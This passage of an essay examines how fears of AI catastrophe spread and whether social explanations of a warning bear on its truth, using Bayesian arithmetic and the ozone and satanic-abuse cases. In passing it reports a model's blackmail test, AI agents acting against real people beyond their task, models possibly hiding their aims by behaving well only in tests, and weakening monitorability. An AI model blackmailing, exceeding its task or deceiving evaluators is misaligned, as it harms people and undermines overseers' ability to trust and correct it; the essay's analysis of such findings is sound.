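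The same problem affects smaller comparisons. Coxon's resignation drew far more attention than Mrinank Sharma's had seven months earlier. Timing, publicity and luck may not fully explain the difference, because Coxon's readers were also living with more capable AI. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown almost fourfold between the two resignations.

Researchers can still study the effect of claims-making if they choose comparisons in which the technology hardly differs, such as between two dates a few days apart. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by about 2 percent in three days, which is too little to explain why AFP was discussing human extinction three days after Coxon resigned.

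Another way is to compare different groups over the same period. In YouGov's polls, American liberals became much more worried about AI ending humanity between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives hardly changed. Both groups lived in the same country with the same AI models. Better models may explain why some people became more worried, but they can't by themselves explain why the two groups differed. To explain that, we need to know whom each group listens to and trusts, which sociologists of social problems are good at finding out.

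METR's figures also don't measure danger. Most of its tasks involve software, and a model that can do 27 hours of programming isn't 27 times as likely to kill anyone as a model that can do one hour. The danger depends too on what the model is trying to do, what it has access to and whether people can stop it, and these don't all change in the same direction as ability. Anthropic's later models, for example, were more capable than Claude Opus 4 but did better in the blackmail test. But a more capable model could also be better at recognising a test and behaving well until it is over.

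## Does knowing how a claim spread tell us whether it is true?

Even if a sociologist could fully explain why American liberals became more worried about AI ending humanity while conservatives didn't, the explanation wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

### The genetic fallacy

Someone who accepts or rejects a belief just because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, gives the example of rejecting smoking bans because Nazi Germany had them. Smoking is harmful no matter who first banned it, and doctors would have discovered this even if the Nazis had never existed.

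The origin of a belief sometimes matters, however. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, compares ways of forming beliefs by how often they lead to the truth. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away, the cat is probably on the mat. If they had asked a Magic 8 Ball instead, its answer would not have depended on where the cat was. Learning that they relied on the toy removes any reason to trust their answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because a Magic 8 Ball is right half the time. To conclude that the belief is false, we would need to know that they used a method that usually gives wrong answers. Such methods are rare, though Klement gives the example of teenagers who are determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

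In philosophy, a debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining its origin. It works only if people would have formed the belief whether or not it was true. Showing that a belief has a cause is not enough, because good evidence causes beliefs too. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief.

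Jacob Coxon may fear AI because he worked at two AI companies, but that experience is a reason to listen to him if safer technology would have left him less afraid. It is harder to say what to conclude from his reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. If the book's argument is sound, reading it was a good way to learn about the danger.

People often try to explain away Eliezer Yudkowsky's warnings about AI. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he advises readers to be suspicious of such explanations for beliefs they already dislike. He also thinks a belief's origins matter less when there is plenty of direct evidence. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a dream about a snake, but nobody holds this against the theory now that experiments have confirmed it. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophe, so it is reasonable to ask where the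 belief came from.

### The idea and the thing

The philosopher Ian Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, distinguishes constructing an idea from constructing the thing it is about. The idea of the quark, a particle inside protons and neutrons, has a history involving physicists and their laboratories, but quarks would exist even if nobody had thought of them. Hacking admits that he confused the two in an earlier book, which said that child abuse was "a real evil" and was "nevertheless constructed". People constructed the concept of child abuse, but the evil is what adults do to children.

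People constructed AI catastrophe as a public issue through books, grants, open letters and polls. Whether a catastrophe happens depends on what machines can do and how people use them.

Hacking also distinguishes unmasking an idea, or showing what purposes it serves, from refuting it, or showing that it is false. He illustrates this with two books by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. In one, MacKenzie showed that British statisticians developed methods such as correlation partly to support eugenics, but the methods still work. In the other, he showed that measures of nuclear missile accuracy served people who wanted to build more missiles, and also that nobody had found the one correct measure. Only the second book gives readers a reason to distrust the numbers. Similarly, showing that a frightening statistic about AI helped a charity raise money does not refute the statistic, but showing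 that "half of AI researchers" were 81 people out of 162 gives readers a reason to distrust it.

Sometimes an idea and the thing it describes affect each other. Hacking notes that a woman whom officials classify as a refugee may learn what they expect of refugees and behave accordingly, whereas quarks don't respond to being called quarks. In this respect the idea of AI catastrophe is more like the idea of the refugee, because fear of AI helped to start OpenAI.

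### Putting numbers on a warning

We can use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to work out how much a warning should change someone's mind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a person starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, meaning that AI will cause a catastrophe unless people change course. We can picture this as 1,000 possible worlds, with 50 where the danger is real and 950 where it isn't.

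Now suppose that experts issue warnings in 60 percent of the dangerous worlds and 20 percent of the safe ones, so that warnings are three times as likely if the danger is real. That makes 30 dangerous worlds with warnings and 190 safe ones. A person who hears the warnings must be in one of these 220 worlds, so the warnings nearly triple the estimated chance of danger, from 5 percent to about 14 percent (30 out of 220).

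Suppose instead that donors, career incentives and exciting books would produce warnings in 60 percent of dangerous worlds and 60 percent of safe ones. There would then be warnings in 30 dangerous worlds and 570 safe ones, so 30 of the 600 worlds with warnings, or 5 percent, would be dangerous. The person should return to the original estimate but has no reason to go below it. A complete social explanation means the warnings no longer support the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Any arguments or experiments behind the original 5 percent still count.

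Few social explanations are complete in this sense. A sociologist would have to show that the warnings would have been just as common if AI were safe. Showing that donors paid for safety research isn't enough, because they might have stopped paying if the research had kept finding nothing wrong. If the explanation succeeds only partly, and warnings are still one and a half times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the estimate is about 7 percent.

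The number of warnings matters only if people reach their conclusions separately. Suppose someone puts the chance of danger at 5 percent and then hears two warnings, each three times as likely if the danger is real. The first raises the estimate to about 14 percent. The second raises it to about 32 percent if it is independent, but leaves it at 14 if the second person is just repeating the first. Many insiders read the same books, so their warnings may not be independent. Someone who took the 5 percent from a survey of AI researchers has also already counted those researchers' views, and would count them twice by adding their warnings.

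The same arithmetic applies to scepticism. If people are three times as likely to dismiss the danger when it isn't real as when it is, hearing a dismissal should lower the estimated chance of catastrophe from 5 percent to just under 2. But perhaps executives would dismiss the danger whether or not it is real because they have AI to sell, and columnists because their readers dislike regulation. Explaining their scepticism this way returns the estimate to 5 percent but doesn't raise it any higher.

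### A true alarm and a false one

Ozone depletion turned out to be real, but satanic ritual abuse, as campaigners described it in the 1980s, did not. Comparing them shows how much people at the time could have learned from how the claims were made.

The ozone scientists were campaigners too. According to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland combined their 1974 warning with a call for a boycott. In Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*, the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon says that people understood the message about skin cancer. But Brooks reported in *Wolf!*, an editorial in an oceanography magazine, that some people asked why ozone over Antarctica mattered when Los Angeles had too much of it.

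Sceptics also had a social explanation for the alarm. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) pointed out that Al Gore, who was sounding the alarm, chaired the Senate subcommittee that oversaw NASA's budget, and that activists wanted President Bush to attend a United Nations environmental summit. NASA had warned that February that an ozone hole might open over the far north, and none did that year. The magazine was right to doubt that forecast but wrong to treat the wider danger as politics. In a simulation described in UCAR's *Ozone past and future*, two-thirds of the ozone present worldwide in 1980 would have gone by 2065 if nobody had controlled the gases that destroy it. Countries did control them, and the 2025 Antarctic hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency.

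Claims about satanic abuse began in the United States and spread to Britain in the late 1980s. Armson's *Signs of the Devil* lists the allegations, which included mind control, cannibalism and human sacrifice by organised groups at every level of society. The people who made them often had professional qualifications. In 1993, Christianity Today's *Memories of Satanic Ritual Abuse* called survivors' testimony "compelling evidence" and cited a professional literature on the subject. Pacific Standard's *Conviction of Things Not Seen* reports that courts sent dozens of innocent people to prison.

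Britain's Department of Health paid the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine to investigate claims of satanic abuse, and in 1994 she reported finding no evidence of it (*Forked tails and forked tongues*, Times Higher Education, 1998). She did find a few cases in which abusers had used rituals, but not as part of a satanic cult.

| | Ozone depletion | Satanic ritual abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Claims-makers | Chemists, then other scientists and environmentalists | Therapists, social workers, some police officers, self-described survivors |
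| What frightened people | Skin cancer | Harm to children |
| Sceptics' social explanation | Research budgets and green politics | Religious fear and suggestive interviews |
| Physical evidence at first | No measured ozone loss | No bodies |
| Response to missing evidence | Measure gases in the upper atmosphere | Say that the cults had destroyed it |
| What investigators found | Ozone loss caused by chlorine | No satanic network |

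The first four rows would not have helped anyone tell the true claim from the false one. Sincere experts supported both claims, the predicted consequences were frightening, and neither claim had direct proof.

The claims-makers differed in how they dealt with missing evidence. Other scientists knew from Molina and Rowland's theory which gases to look for, and their measurements could have proved it wrong. After the Antarctic ozone hole appeared, some scientists blamed air movements or the sun instead of chlorine. In August and September 1987 NASA flew aircraft into the hole and found that ozone levels fell where levels of a reactive form of chlorine rose. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting the gases, on 16 September, before the scientists announced the findings. "When Montreal was signed, we were less certain", the American government scientist Sean Davis says of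 the risks in The Conversation's *Ozone hole is both environmental success story and global threat* (2018).

The journalist Rosie Waterhouse wrote that investigators of the satanic abuse claims had found "no bodies, no bones, no blood stains, nothing". *Speak of the Devil*, in the Therapeutic Care Journal, quotes her and adds that believers tended to dismiss the need for evidence. One believer, quoted in Pacific Standard, said that the cultists cremated the victims and used the ashes. This made the claim compatible with finding bodies or finding none. But a large number of killers would be unlikely to destroy every trace, so the absence of bodies should have counted heavily against the claim.

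That left the testimony, and psychologists later tested whether the interviews could have produced it without any abuse. In a 1998 experiment by Sena Garven and colleagues, a visitor read a story to young children at a day-care centre. A week later, interviewers asked the children whether he had done various things he hadn't, such as throwing a crayon. The children wrongly agreed 17 percent of the time when asked leading questions alone, and 58 percent of the time when the interviewers added techniques from a famous American ritual-abuse case, such as praising some answers and saying what other children had said. A debunking argument needs this kind of evidence, which shows how easily the method produces false claims.

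A claim isn't probably false just because it rests on testimony. Victims of abuse by Catholic priests spoke out for years before the church's own files confirmed many of their accounts. Kate Richardson, in *Dissecting Disbelief*, asks why people in Britain deny ritual abuse, and complains that the press paid too little attention to convictions and other supporting evidence. Richardson defines ritual abuse loosely as organised abuse in a ritual or ceremonial setting. Some such cases are real, so the complaint may be fair even though there was no satanic network. But explaining why people disbelieved in the network does not provide evidence that it existed, just as NASA's budget was not evidence against ozone loss.

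Warnings about AI have something in common with both cases. Researchers have published experiments that others can repeat and that might have come out differently. But many people who issue warnings also say that a model might behave well in tests because it is hiding its aims. The worry is reasonable, but it could make good behaviour as uninformative as the missing bodies. Researchers can partly avoid this by measuring how often models recognise tests and by saying in advance what results would reassure them.

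### What can be checked now?

The claim about AI catastrophe has several parts, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Part of the claim | Evidence available now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff fear a catastrophe | Public posts and signed letters | An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff |
| Present safeguards are too weak | Incident reports and audits | Agreement on what would be strong enough |
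| People are losing the ability to oversee models | Tests of current models | Tests of future models |
| Much more capable systems would seek power | Experiments on current models | The systems themselves |
| Companies and governments wouldn't stop them in time | Their record with other dangers | Their response to this one |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control would follow | Arguments and scenarios | Any past case |

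We can find out what staff believe mostly by asking them. The posts that followed Coxon's resignation show that some senior people are frightened, but frightened people may be more likely than others to post.

Outsiders can also check which safeguards exist. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An auditor could confirm that these measures are in place, but not that they would contain a much more capable system.

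The institute's December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening.

Evidence about the present raises the estimated probability of a future catastrophe only if that evidence is more likely in a world heading for catastrophe. Weak oversight in 2026 is more likely in such a world, but it would also appear in a world where engineers fixed the problem two years later.

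In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) points out that worries about catastrophe mostly concern systems that people have yet to build, so anyone who describes a path to catastrophe must either argue for claims about the future or assume them. Bales assumes several, including that no single government or company dominates the world and that change is slow enough for people to follow. He then argues that harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could make each other worse and end in catastrophe. Readers can check whether this conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not whether the assumptions will hold. Bales compares the exercise to NASA studying how a space mission might fail, which doesn't require showing that the mission will fail.

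History also doesn't provide a useful success rate for predictions of human extinction. Every past one has failed, but nobody would be alive to record one that came true, so the failures are weaker evidence against a new prediction than they seem.

### How far could a constructionist go?

A strict constructionist, who asserts nothing about AI itself, could describe how people made AI catastrophe a public issue and how their opponents replied, but could not call the fear exaggerated or justified. They also could not use the debunking argument that the warnings would have spread just as widely if AI were safe, because that argument relies on a claim about AI.

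A contextual constructionist, who may use evidence about conditions, could go further and say that some insiders' fear is well documented, that the "half of AI researchers" claim misreports a survey, and that models are becoming harder to monitor. They could also say how much a social explanation weakens the testimony on either side, if they had evidence of what people would have said in other circumstances.

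Joel Best, who defends contextual constructionism, co-edited a book on satanism with James Richardson and David Bromley in 1991. Its title, *The Satanism Scare*, implies that the alarm was unfounded. The editors had good grounds for this, because the alarm was about crimes that had supposedly already happened, and investigators had looked for bodies without finding them. Nobody can look for the victims of a future catastrophe, so a contextual constructionist could call particular claims about AI false or well supported, but would have no comparable basis for calling the whole fear a scare.
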